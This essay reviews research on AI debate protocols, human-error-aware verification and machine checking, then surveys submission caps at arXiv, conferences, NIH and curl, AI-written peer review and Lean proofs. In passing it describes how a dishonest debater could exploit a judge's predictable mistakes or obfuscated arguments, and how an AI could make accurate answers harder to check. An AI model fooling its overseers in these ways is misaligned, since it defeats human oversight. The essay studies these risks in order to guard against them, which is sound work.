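*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a debate the judge has to read. A question here is a function f that takes an input of n bits and returns 0 or 1. One debater argues for 0 and the other for 1, taking turns to write messages. The judge reads one bit at a time, from either the input or the transcript, and can use earlier bits to choose the next. A valid protocol lets the honest side force the right verdict on every input, whatever the other side does. The debate query complexity of f is the smallest number of bits a judge needs to read under a valid protocol, however long the transcript is.

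Any computation of this kind can run on a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. An AND gate, for instance, outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. If a circuit with s gates computes f, then:

debate query complexity of f ≤ log₂(s) + 3

The proof uses cross-examination. Alice, who argues that the answer is 0, writes down the output of every gate. Bob then gives the address of one gate. The judge reads the address, which takes log₂(s) bits for a circuit of s gates, and then three more bits: the output Alice claimed for that gate and the gate's two inputs. Bob wins if the output doesn't follow from the inputs, or if he points to the final gate and Alice's record shows a 1 there. Otherwise Alice wins. The honest side can always win, for the same reason as with the invoices.

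For a circuit with 2^20 gates, Alice writes 1,048,576 bits, one per gate. Bob's address takes 20 bits, and the judge reads 20 + 3 = 23 bits in total, about 0.002% of the transcript. If the circuit is twice as large, the judge reads 24 bits. For a circuit with about a billion gates (2^30), the judge reads 33.

The main theorem extends this to everything that debate can decide efficiently. It shows that these problems are exactly the ones whose debate query complexity is O(log n), meaning at most some constant times log n. (The precise class is PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with one addition: for each input length, the judge may use a prepared crib sheet of polynomial length.)

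In one direction, the proof starts from the 2018 result that every such problem has a debate with a polynomial-time judge. Alice writes out that judge's computation gate by gate, and Bob points to one gate, so the new judge doesn't have to repeat the whole computation. If the computation takes n³ gates, that gate's address has log₂(n³) = 3 log₂(n) bits, and any other polynomial number of gates also gives a multiple of log n.

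The other direction concerns a judge who reads at most a·log₂(n) bits. After each bit, the judge has at most two possible positions to read next, so across all possible debates the judge reads fewer than n^a different positions. The debaters can skip any rounds the judge would never read, and a table of polynomial size can list everything the judge might do. With that table, an ordinary fast judge can decide the problem.

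The same counting argument shows that if the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge has to read at least log₂(n) of the available bits. Even a judge who chooses bits at random and may be wrong a third of the time has to read at least log₂(n) − 3 bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that a million-bit input requires only around 20 queries, regardless of how complex the problem is. Twenty is roughly the minimum for a question that depends on the whole input. If the old judge's computation takes n³ gates on an n-bit input, the result guarantees only that 63 queries are enough. A higher power of n would raise that number, though these numbers are all tiny next to a million.

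### Debaters with limited computing power

The 2018 theorem lets the honest debater use an exponential amount of computing, which no real system has. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) require the honest debater to run in polynomial time while the judge does far less work, and call this doubly-efficient debate.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues motivate their theory with the example of a language model that drafts a long contract. A misplaced comma can cost millions, so every passage has to be right, and only human judgement can determine whether it is. Paying experts to read the whole contract for a single training example would be too expensive. They model human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions. Classical results about checking a single powerful system do not hold in general when the computation can consult an oracle, and they recover the guarantee by making two systems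 compete.

Suppose the task takes T steps, some of which consult human judgement. With cross-examination, the honest debater needs time of order T log T, which is not much more than the task itself takes. The number of human judgements the judge needs does not grow with T. The honest side wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. For a contract, a rater would see a fixed number of sentences, no matter how long the document is.

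People don't always agree, so a second version lets each answer be partly random. The 2018 paper left open how to stop a dishonest debater from choosing the random outcomes so that each step looked plausible but the end result was extremely improbable. In the 2023 protocol, Alice states a probability for each step, and the outcome depends on random numbers from both sides, so neither controls it. Bob can stop at any step and dispute the stated probability.

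One example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice excludes a study and says there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob disputes this, the question goes to human raters. Alice wins if close to 75% of them see the flaw.

The number of human judgements this version needs grows with K², where K measures how sensitive the final result is to small changes in people's answers. If every probability shifts by at most one percentage point, the result shifts by at most K points. In a fragile task, K can be about as large as T, the number of steps. The protocol saves human effort only if K is well below √T, which is 1,000 for a task with a million steps.

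A constant number of ratings can also be large. A task that asks people one question and returns the answer has a K of about 1. For K = 1, the protocol as printed has the judge collect 192 × 150² × ln 100 ratings of the disputed step, or about 20 million. Most of these are needed because the judge checks Alice's probability to within 1/600. A computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants, and a practical protocol could surely accept a wider margin, but the theorem does not show that a few ratings are enough.

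### From bits to minutes

Twenty-three bits take up about as much space as three letters of text. The judge can read them almost instantly, but also has to know what they mean. This is easy for a circuit, because a small table gives the correct output for each type of gate.

In an argument about a contract, the disputed step might be whether one clause conflicts with a definition sixty pages earlier. A lawyer could need an afternoon to answer that, and a court much longer, but the theory counts the question as one query. *Debate is efficient with your time* lists queries about human values as an open problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) also aims to use few queries to an oracle for human judgement, which answers every question with yes or no.

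Irving and colleagues illustrated a similar worry with the example of a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. One debater, Alice, claims that the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8, and the other, Bob, replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem. The debaters have to keep going until they reach an inference so simple that the judge can check it without understanding the terms. Irving and colleagues admit that this should make readers uneasy, and that a statement that only looks logical might contain a flaw.

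Still, the theory can hold even if some steps are hard. Suppose the judge must read 2,000 words of context to assess the disputed step, which takes over eight minutes at the average speed for non-fiction. If the steps stay that size, judging a contract ten times as long still takes about eight minutes, plus slightly more time to find the place. The more serious restriction is that the work has to break down into steps that a person can judge separately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that their 2023 results apply only if a person with enough patience could have checked the entire written argument. The theorem doesn't apply to a system that reaches a correct answer but can't write out its reasons in this form.

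The transcript also grows with the computation. Alice must write out all one million gate values, and Bob must search them. Cross-examination moves this work from the person to a machine, which may be worthwhile when machine time is cheap. But if Bob skims, a short judgement is no longer evidence about the steps he missed.

### Evenly matched debaters

The debaters in the query result have unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computing power as an open problem. The 2023 protocols address part of this problem, but a limited debater can still face an obfuscated argument, whose error it can't find with a feasible amount of computation.

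Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two systems of equal ability, one of which is truthful. They offer a way to check a single system when the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same even if a small fraction of the human answers are wrong. If the result depends on 10,000 human judgements and doesn't change when up to 1% of them are wrong, a checker can work with about 1/0.01, or 100, judgements, ignoring constants and smaller factors.

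Random checks can't work for every computation. If one wrong answer among 10,000 could flip the result, random checks would probably miss it, and a checker without an opponent would have to verify all of the answers. A capable Bob could point directly to the wrong one, so debate has an advantage in such cases. That advantage shrinks when people's answers are random, because the 2023 protocol also takes much more work when the result is sensitive to small changes.

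Equal ability doesn't guarantee that training will produce good debaters. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that a winning strategy can exist without the system being able to learn it. The earlier theorems assume that the debaters know how the judge decides, whereas in this paper they learn it from verdicts, one question at a time. The paper constructs cases in which competing debaters never learn the right answers, while debaters who cooperate to learn from the judge learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. Competition may therefore work well for exposing a particular lie but poorly for learning what the judge considers true.

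### Judges who make mistakes

The query result assumes a judge who never misreads a gate. A judge who is nearly always right may not be nearly as good, because the verdict depends on a single check and the debaters choose which step the judge sees.

A judge who consistently misjudges one step in 10,000 will misjudge about 105 steps in a transcript of 2^20. If Alice is honest and Bob can predict the judge's mistakes, Bob can win by pointing to one of those steps. Best-of-n sampling finds a reviewer's consistent mistakes in much the same way. Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote among several judges, which helps with individual lapses but not with mistakes that most people share.

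The random version of the 2023 protocol only partly avoids this problem, because it allows people to disagree but still treats the overall pattern of their answers as the standard of truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when people are wrong about some questions.

Wrong verdicts also affect training. Lechner and colleagues show that for any constant d above 1, there are problems on which the best learner makes d mistakes when all verdicts are correct, but at least on the order of d × k mistakes when k verdicts are wrong. With d = 20, 50 wrong verdicts could cause about 1,000 mistakes. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, 50 wrong labels need not cause many more than 50 mistakes, and the excess grows more slowly than the number of wrong labels. The problems in the proof are worst cases, and typical debates may be less sensitive to wrong verdicts.

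In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) account for human error by including error rates in their protocol's guarantee. A single AI system defends a fixed claim rather than debating another system, and a person asks for details and checks them, choosing at least some of the checks at random.

For each check, let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes when the person does the check correctly, and let c be the lowest chance that the person does it correctly. A false claim fails if the person checks correctly and the check catches the problem, which has a probability of at least c(1 − q), so it passes with a probability of at most 1 − c(1 − q). The person rejects the claim after any failed check and accepts it once it has passed enough checks to bring the chance of accepting a false claim below a chosen limit. This limit holds however the AI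 system adapts its answers.

For example, if q = 0.5 and c = 0.9, a false claim passes each check with a probability of at most 0.55. To keep false acceptances below 5%, the person must require six passes, since 0.55^5 is just over 5% and 0.55^6 is about 2.8%. But a true claim must also pass all six checks, and even if the AI system always answers adequately, its guaranteed chance of doing so is only 0.9^6, or about 53%. Adding checks makes the person less likely to accept a false claim but more likely to reject a true one by mistake.

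Several small checks can sometimes be more reliable than one large one. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways of checking the product of two 20-by-20 matrices with the same total effort. A person who redid the whole multiplication correctly would catch any error, but under their assumptions the person might accept a wrong product up to 6.2% of the time. Five short randomised checks lower that maximum to 3.3% and still accept a correct product at least 91.1% of the time. This advantage depends on how mentally demanding they assume the full multiplication to be. If they halve that value, the single large check also meets their targets.

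Random checks do much worse when a claim may have only one flaw. Zhang and colleagues consider a conference schedule with 100 requirements, such as no speaker being in two rooms at once. If the schedule violates only one requirement, a random check has a 1 in 100 chance of landing on it. If the organiser does each check correctly 90% of the time, the schedule must pass 332 checks to keep false acceptances below 5%, and the guaranteed chance of a schedule with no conflicts passing them all is close to zero. Checking all 100 requirements once would be less work.

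An opponent who knew the schedule could point to the conflict, and the organiser would need only one check, which would be wrong 10% of the time at 90% accuracy. A majority vote of three people checking independently would cut the error to 2.8%. So debate and known error rates could work well together, but only if the 90% holds for the step the opponent chooses. Zhang and colleagues set a similar condition for c, which has to hold even if the AI system presents accurate information in a way that makes it harder to check, so an average success rate across people or tasks isn't enough.

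Nobody has yet measured these error rates in people using the protocol, and Zhang and colleagues note that the number of checks doesn't show how long a review takes. They did simulate a weaker model questioning a stronger one, but without the prescribed checks. On graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 15% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong initial answers unchanged, and 67% of its correct ones. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers and 25% of the correct ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, questioning GPT-5.5 on those harder questions, accepted 37% of the wrong answers and 73% of the correct ones.

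## The view that machine output should be capped at what people can review

Even if debate worked perfectly, someone would still have to judge every item, so some programmers and conference organisers would limit the number of items. The programmer Armin Ronacher argues for such a limit in software in *The Final Bottleneck* (2026). Like Osmani, he notes that reviewing code is now slower than writing it. He argues that when one stage of a process becomes much faster, people have to limit the input.

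His main example is OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent with more than 2,500 open pull requests when he wrote in February 2026. He says making room for a longer queue doesn't help, just as a bigger bathtub still overflows if the tap stays on. After a while, many of the waiting changes are too out of date to merge, and their authors may have lost interest.

Some arithmetic supports this view. Suppose 40 pull requests arrive each day, as in Osmani's example, and a reviewer can handle 16. The backlog grows by 24 a day. After 20 working days, 480 changes are waiting, and a new one at the back of the queue will wait 30 working days. With a second reviewer, the backlog still grows by 8 a day.

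Once inflow is below capacity, small further reductions can greatly shorten the delay. In the simplest queueing model, which assumes random arrivals and exponentially distributed review times, the average time from arrival to verdict is 1/(μ − λ) days, where μ is the number of items the reviewer can handle per day and λ is the number that arrive. With μ = 16, an item takes two days on average if 15.5 arrive daily, one day if 15 arrive, and a quarter of a day if 12 arrive. If 16 or more arrive, the average wait keeps growing, so cutting inflow from 40 to 20 would not be enough to stabilize the queue.

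Ronacher also argues that, even without a queue, people need to understand what machines produce, because if machines can't be accountable for it, people have to be. He is alarmed that more and more programmers tell him they no longer know what is in their own code. Pi, one project he mentions, automatically closes pull requests from untrusted contributors and takes occasional holidays from open-source work.

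### How a submission cap works

A submission cap limits how many items one author or system may submit for review in a given period. It reduces the volume of submissions if enough authors were exceeding the limit. It should also make authors more selective. Someone with ten finished papers who may submit only two has a reason to reread all ten and hold back the weak ones. This moves some of the checking from reviewers to the author.

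The gain in quality depends on how well authors can judge their own work. In the selection model used earlier for best-of-n sampling, true quality has a standard deviation of 1. An author who writes ten papers and submits the two they judge best raises the average quality of their submissions by about 1.3 points if their judgement is perfect, but by less than 0.6 if it is as noisy as the hurried reader's. People who submit AI-written work that they don't understand are probably closer to the second case.

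A cap on submissions doesn't limit the effort behind each one. An author limited to two papers could have an AI system write 100, score them with a model of the reviewers, and submit the top two. This is roughly best-of-n sampling with n = 50, and a tighter cap makes n larger. If the scoring model misses the same errors as the reviewers, the cap could reduce the number of papers they receive but make the average paper more misleading.

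The number of authors can also grow. A group can divide its papers among its members, and strangers who run the same AI tools on the same problem can each submit the result.

The effect of a cap also depends on what it counts. A monthly limit lets authors submit the same number of items however far behind the reviewers are. A limit on open items slows submissions to the pace of review, because an author who has reached it can't submit another until a reviewer finishes with one. If 50 contributors may each have two open pull requests, the queue can't exceed 100, which is about six days' work for a reviewer who handles 16 a day. But the maximum grows with the number of contributors, so 500 of them could have 1,000 open.

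### arXiv's two papers a month

arXiv is the largest server for preprints, which are papers that researchers post without waiting for peer review. Its volunteer moderators check that submissions are suitable but don't referee them. Since October 1, 2026, each person may submit two papers per calendar month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that there used to be a practical limit to how fast anyone could produce separate papers, so moderators only had to restrain people who were well above it. AI has put that limit in doubt. Boboris calls the new rule a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

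arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The last of these led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. In October, the first month under the cap, submissions rose again, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

That is weak evidence that the cap failed. October is a day longer than September, and submissions per day rose by only about 1%, compared with an average of nearly 3% a month over the previous two years. One month is too short to tell whether the cap slowed the growth, and some months are busier than others.

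October also had an unusual source of papers, the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC). This leading conference in theoretical computer science required authors to submit every paper to arXiv before its November 2 deadline. STOC received 1,665 papers, and arXiv's total rose by 1,789 from September to October. The requirement probably explains only part of the rise, because many of the STOC papers would have gone to arXiv anyway and authors posted some of them in other months.

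Total submissions could keep growing even if everyone obeyed the cap. About 21,100 people submitting two papers each would match October's figure. The blogger telescoper (2026) also points out that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, and expects members of large collaborations to take turns submitting.

Moderators' workload might have eased even though the total rose, for example if the cap stopped the people who generated the most support tickets. There seem to be no published figures on this, or on whether moderation became faster or papers better.

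### Conference limits

STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. For 2027, it limited each author to five papers. Its 99-person committee wanted to keep the number of submissions low enough for proper discussion, and expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without new rules. STOC lists 1,665 submissions, roughly double the previous year's total and slightly above the expected range. The limit does not affect an author who used to submit one paper and now submits three.

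The committee's other rules make submitting a paper more demanding. Authors have to put their names on it and allow the organisers to publish it, whether or not the conference accepts it. They also have to record a 20- to 30-minute talk about the work. Authors may use AI to help with the slides and editing, but one of them has to appear in the video and give the talk. STOC treats a paper as withdrawn if the video doesn't arrive on time.

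Unlike the five-paper limit, the video requirement makes it harder for authors to submit papers they don't understand, because they have to explain the proof for 20 minutes. Watching every video would take about 700 hours, so the committee doesn't require reviewers to do it, but it lets them reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the technical merits. That saves time, but it could count against authors who do good research and present it badly. The committee calls all of these rules experiments. Authors will get decisions on February 1, 2027, so it is too early to know whether reviews improved.

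Machine-learning conferences have much looser limits. ICLR, one of the largest, lets each author submit up to 20 papers in 2027. Its organisers say they find it hard to imagine anyone contributing meaningfully to that many, but they worried that a stricter rule at short notice would hurt junior researchers who can't control how many papers their supervisor puts their name on. Fewer than 0.2% of authors submitted more than 20 the year before. Many of them had unusually low acceptance rates, and none had more than 20 papers accepted.

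ICLR also has a stricter rule for newcomers. An author may appear on only one paper that has no author with enough publishing experience to serve as a reviewer. The rule is meant to ensure that groups who add to the reviewing load can also share it. About 20% of the 2026 submissions had no author qualified to review, and about 40% of those came from people with several such papers. The rule could therefore have removed at most about 8% of that year's submissions, and fewer in practice, because each of these people could still have submitted one. CVPR, a computer-vision conference, has a similar rule for newcomers and a limit of 25 papers for everyone.

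According to STOC's committee, ICLR received 60,000 submissions for 2027, up from 20,000 for 2026. The limits may have prevented a larger increase, but they didn't bring volume down to what reviewers could handle before. ICLR's organisers say they plan to share data on the results with other conferences.

### Grant applications

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), a US agency that funds medical research, adopted a cap before most of these conferences did. Since September 25, 2025, it has accepted at most six applications per lead investigator per year. According to Ohio State University's *Annual limit on applications and AI use in grant proposals*, the cap covers resubmissions and applications with several lead investigators, but not training grants. Counting every lead investigator partly closes the loophole in arXiv's rule, since two people can't share an application and have it count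 for only one of them, but a team could still name a different leader each time.

UIC's *NIH to Limit AI Use, Cap P.I. Grant Applications* reports that NIH said it had seen some investigators submit large numbers of applications. In an extreme case, one investigator submitted more than 40 in a single review round, according to the agency's notice, cited in Almeida (2026), *NIH Just Capped Grant Applications at Six Per Year*.

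The rule affects about 1.3% of applicants, according to Ground News' *NIH Warns Researchers to Avoid AI in Grant Applications*. Even if each of them had been submitting 12 applications a year, the cap would remove only about 8 applications for every 100 applicants. It can stop someone from submitting 40 applications but would do little about a general rise from one application per person to two. It is unclear whether reviews have become faster or better since the cap took effect.

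NIH combined the cap with a rule against applications that AI has substantially developed. UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* requires the university's investigators to certify that their applications comply. Unlike the cap, the NIH rule is meant to limit the AI work behind each application, but it relies heavily on applicants' honesty.

### curl and the flood of security reports

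The software project curl has tried several ways to slow the reports it receives, and its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has documented the results. The software transfers data over the internet and has billions of installations, so a flaw in it can affect many people. For years the project ran a bug bounty, which paid outsiders for finding security flaws.

In September 2025, curl received three or four security reports a week. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes a team of seven maintainers who usually replied within an hour but took anywhere from hours to several days to assess a report. Most reports turned out not to describe a security flaw, and AI tools were making such reports easier to write. According to a Russian news item, *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026), figures that Stenberg published in January 2026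 showed that the share of reports the team confirmed had fallen from over 15% to under 5%.

curl ended the bounty at the start of February 2026. This wasn't a cap, but it removed the financial reason to send in a report and hope for the best. The worst reports did largely disappear. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, says that made-up reports have been practically gone since the spring. AI models also improved over the same period, and Stenberg's posts don't separate the two causes.

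The volume of reports didn't fall, and Stenberg's slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) describe many good ones, which take longer to assess than bad ones. A maintainer can quickly dismiss a false report that mentions a nonexistent function, for example, but someone has to work out whether the bug in a technically correct report is a security problem and how serious it is. The slides quote a calculation by the company Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a large business program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would cost $128,000 in labour, about 400 times as much as the scan.

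curl then stopped accepting reports for the whole of July. Stenberg's *curl summer of bliss* (2026) explains that the maintainers needed rest after about four months of heavy pressure. They also postponed the next release by two weeks to allow time for reports that had piled up. Three weeks after the project reopened, reports were arriving slowly, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of August 23, 2026. But Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of September 5, 2026 mentions an "extensive queue", most of it from a single security firm, Aisle. By October 9, curl had 24 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, which Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of October 9, 2026 calls a record for the project. The pause gave the maintainers a rest, but it didn't reduce the number of flaws that people were finding.

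Later in October, the project was receiving about ten reports a day, around 20 times the rate of a year earlier. It decided to handle low- and medium-severity reports in public from October 26 so that more people could help. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, acknowledges that this doesn't reduce the work per report and gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw.

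curl does have a true cap, but it covers proposed changes to the code and not security reports. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of October 24, 2026 says that each contributor may now have only two pull requests open at once, whether or not they use AI. The project wants people to finish each change properly before they offer another. Stenberg suspects that some contributors don't understand the code their agents wrote. He introduced the rule too recently for its effects to be clear.

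A cap on security reports would be hard to define. On November 5, a scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl a single email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. A cap on messages would count that email as one submission. Stenberg points out in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) that curl had asked for the scan, and that other people with similar tools would probably have found the same flaws and reported them separately. A limit per sender would then have led to more messages about the same flaws.

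Other projects have imposed stricter limits on contributors. According to Huxiu's *AI太会写代码，人类已经审不过来了* (2026), the terminal program Ghostty banned AI-generated contributions and introduced a system in which trusted people vouch for newcomers. The problem extends beyond software. Newsroom America reported in November 2026 that Donald Knuth, the author of *The Art of Computer Programming*, had temporarily stopped accepting error reports for his books because readers with AI could produce them faster than he could check them.

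### Delays, newcomers and work that cannot wait

A cap delays good work along with bad. Avasthi (2026), who wrote her criticism of arXiv's rule with help from Claude, objects that human bandwidth now determines how much science enters the record each month. She argues that AI and automated laboratories let a researcher go from a question to a result in days. Rejected papers also count towards arXiv's limit, so a researcher whose two submissions are both rejected has to wait until the next month to post anything else.

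One reply is that good papers already wait when moderators are overwhelmed, so the cap would slow a few prolific authors and speed things up for everyone else. Gooding (2026), writing for the security company Socket, lists delays to good papers among the effects of the flood of submissions. The reply is plausible if prolific authors account for much of the queue. If the growth comes from many people who each submit one or two papers, the cap delays some good work without shortening the wait for the rest. arXiv could help settle this by publishing moderation times before and after October 1 and the number of papers per submitter.

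Avasthi also notes that submissions in arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years, while total submissions doubled. The cap applies equally to every category. Limiting only the fastest-growing fields would spare researchers elsewhere, although authors might then file their papers under a different subject. STOC instead handles hard cases by letting authors request an exception, but someone has to review those requests too.

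Newcomers face the clearest disadvantage, because established researchers can more easily find a co-author who meets a conference's requirements. At ICLR 2026, organisers rejected a quarter of the papers with no author qualified to review before full review, and the rest had about half the acceptance rate of papers with an author on the programme committee. These figures support limiting such submissions if the aim is to save reviewers' time. But ICLR also says that many of these papers were excellent, and a limit based on experience would apply to those papers too. It also gives newcomers a reason to offer authorship to a senior researcher who contributed nothing. ICLR admits this and says it is watching for such arrangements.

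The rules can also hurt co-authors. If a professor exceeds CVPR's limit of 25, the organisers reject the excess papers without review, and one of those could be a student's only submission.

These drawbacks may be acceptable for papers, which can usually wait a month, but an attacker may find the same flaw while a security report waits. Stenberg argues that ignoring real flaws because AI found them would betray curl's users. Even minor flaws are hard to reject, because if curl refuses to register one as a vulnerability, someone can appeal and another organisation can then register it. He would rather decline more reports about bizarre combinations of settings that no real program uses, though someone must still read each report to decide.

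Ronacher isn't sure throttling can last either. He expects that if machines keep getting faster, the most capable one available will have to review each change before a person sees it. He worries that people would then rubber-stamp the results each morning, and he says he doesn't know what would make such a system work.

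## The view that machines should do most of the checking

Ronacher guesses that a machine will have to review each change before a person does. Some people consider this a good plan rather than a last resort. A checker that reads as fast as the author writes can keep up with any volume, so people would stop trying to read everything and spend their time deciding what is worth doing.

Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, argues for dividing the review of scientific papers between humans and machines. Human reviewers would read a short brief and judge whether the research is worth pursuing, while machines would check the experimental record, for instance by rerunning the analysis. A paper would have to pass both. Kostakos considers a rerun far better evidence of rigour than a tired reviewer's skim of the methods section, and suspects that reviewers already give papers to a model. *How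 Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) cites a detector that classified about 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026 as entirely AI-generated.

A machine checker could let an overloaded reviewer spend more time on the changes most likely to be faulty. In an invented example, 40 pull requests arrive in a day and eight contain a serious fault. A reviewer who gives each one 12 minutes notices half of the faults, so four get through. Now suppose a machine reads all 40 and passes on the 16 it rates most likely to be faulty. The reviewer can spend half an hour on each of these. If those 16 include seven of the eight faulty changes and the reviewer notices six of those seven, only two faults get through.

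The result depends on how well the machine chooses, because no person sees a fault that it wrongly clears. If it picks 16 changes no better than chance, they will include about three of the eight faulty ones, and the reviewer would have done better to skim everything. With these numbers, the machine is worth using only if it passes at least five of the faulty changes to the reviewer.

### AI and expert reviews of the same papers

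*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI reviews with reviews that experts wrote under unusually good conditions. The 124 manuscripts came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to read a full draft and write at least a page and a half of advice before the author submits it to a journal. The experts wrote 134 reviews, and 88% of the 74 authors who answered a survey rated the quality of the reviews they received as high or very high.

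Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript under two conditions: with the experts' instructions and no tools, and with a custom prompt and web search. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared the AI and human reviews overall and in up to seven areas, such as methods and communication, and rated each review from 0 to 10. It compared every pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times.

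The AI reviews written with web access won 132 of the 134 pairs. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) explains that GPT-5.5's choice in the other two changed with the order of the reviews. Three former journal editors each compared ten pairs without knowing that AI had written one of the reviews, and preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements. King and Worthington report that the AI review ranked higher in 87% to 100% of pairs across all these comparisons, both overall and in every area.

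They also checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. They counted errors in 57 of 1,039 assessments of claims (5.5%) from the AI reviews written without tools, and in 152 of 956 (15.9%) from the human reviews.

This check is better evidence than the preferences. The editors hadn't read the manuscripts, so they may have rewarded reviews that merely looked thorough, which is also the weakness of brief review. King and Worthington tested for this. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that the AI reviews kept their lead among reviews of similar length, and also when the human reviews had an AI writing style. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5, given the full manuscript, still preferred the AI review in at least 132 pairs, but that is one AI model's opinion of another's work. The error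 count has gaps too, since it treats criticisms too vague to verify as harmless and doesn't count flaws that a review missed.

Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, relays further criticisms: nearly all of the manuscripts were quantitative, an AI model had devised the areas of comparison, and the editors may not have known the subjects well. Erz still thinks language models are excellent reviewers and has one review drafts before showing them to colleagues.

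Other comparisons are less one-sided. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 manuscripts at the journal BMJ Open in which human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT, and one of 40 cardiology manuscripts in which two editors rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. The largest trial so far was at AAAI-26, an AI conference that added one AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. Authors and committee members there rated the AI reviews above the human ones at finding technical errors, according to *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*

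King and Worthington didn't test whether AI reviews help editors decide what to publish, or whether authors' revisions improved their papers. They suggest, among other things, that journals publish an official review prompt, and that authors submit the resulting AI review with a letter about any remaining disagreements. An author could then revise a paper until the AI review contained no more objections, which would tailor the paper to that reviewer. The plan Turner describes includes a second AI review, using a prompt that the journal keeps secret. That would catch papers tailored to the wording of the public prompt, but probably not those that exploit a blind spot in the model.

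### When people work with stronger models

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) found that people often neither improved a machine's output nor left good output alone. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers completed short professional tasks, such as analysing an A/B test or revising a report on a financial expansion. Merali randomly gave each person one of 13 language models or no AI. A task took about 26 minutes on average and paid $15, plus another $15 if expert graders gave the work at least 5 out of 7.

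On tasks that required only analysis and writing, people without AI averaged 3.52 and people with AI averaged 4.34. The graders also marked answers the models produced alone. Their scores rose by 0.51 points with each tenfold increase in training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model), and the best models averaged above 6. But people who used the models scored about 4.35 whichever model they had. They improved on the answers of weak models, which scored 3.3 to 3.7 alone, but did worse than the strongest models, which scored 5 to 6 alone.

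Merali suggests that users settle for a fixed level of quality. But users who submitted the strongest models' answers unchanged would have had a good chance of the bonus, so those who stopped at 4.35 were giving up likely earnings. Perhaps they didn't recognise how good the answers were. Or they may have asked for help with parts of the task and never seen a complete answer like the ones the graders marked. The trial doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and it is only indirect evidence about reviewers because none of the participants had the job of checking finished work. There was no clear trend (p ≈ 0.85), but there could still be a small one.

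The pattern may also depend on the profession. An earlier paper, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), reports a similar trial with 300 professional translators, whose grades did improve with better models, by 0.18 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute. That would be roughly 0.3 points on the later trial's scale. Translators may recognise a better translation more easily than consultants recognise a better report.

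### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has the clearest example of machine checking. People and AI systems can write theorems and their proofs in Lean, a programming language. Each step of a proof must follow from fixed logical rules, and a small program called the kernel checks every step and rejects the proof if any of them fails.

Nobody needs to trust whatever found the proof. An AI system can make a million bad attempts without making Lean's kernel more likely to accept a false step, unless one of them happens to hit a bug in the kernel. Best-of-n sampling is therefore far less dangerous here than with a human judge. Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't require the capable opponent that cross-examination depends on, because the kernel checks every step, not just one that somebody picks out.

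AI developers relied heavily on the proof checker Lean in autumn 2026. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) reports that on October 18 the company's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and had translated it into Lean the next day. Mathematicians call this automatic translation autoformalisation, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported in November that it is changing their field.

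On November 23, Anthropic published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979. OpenAI published a different proof less than four hours later. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that the conjecture concerns the permanent of a matrix, which resembles the determinant but has no minus signs. Computing the determinant of an n-by-n matrix takes only a polynomial number of additions and multiplications. The new proofs show that the permanent takes more, at least on the order of exp((log n)^(4/3)) in Anthropic's proof and exp((log n)^(5/4)) in OpenAI's, ignoring constants in the exponents.

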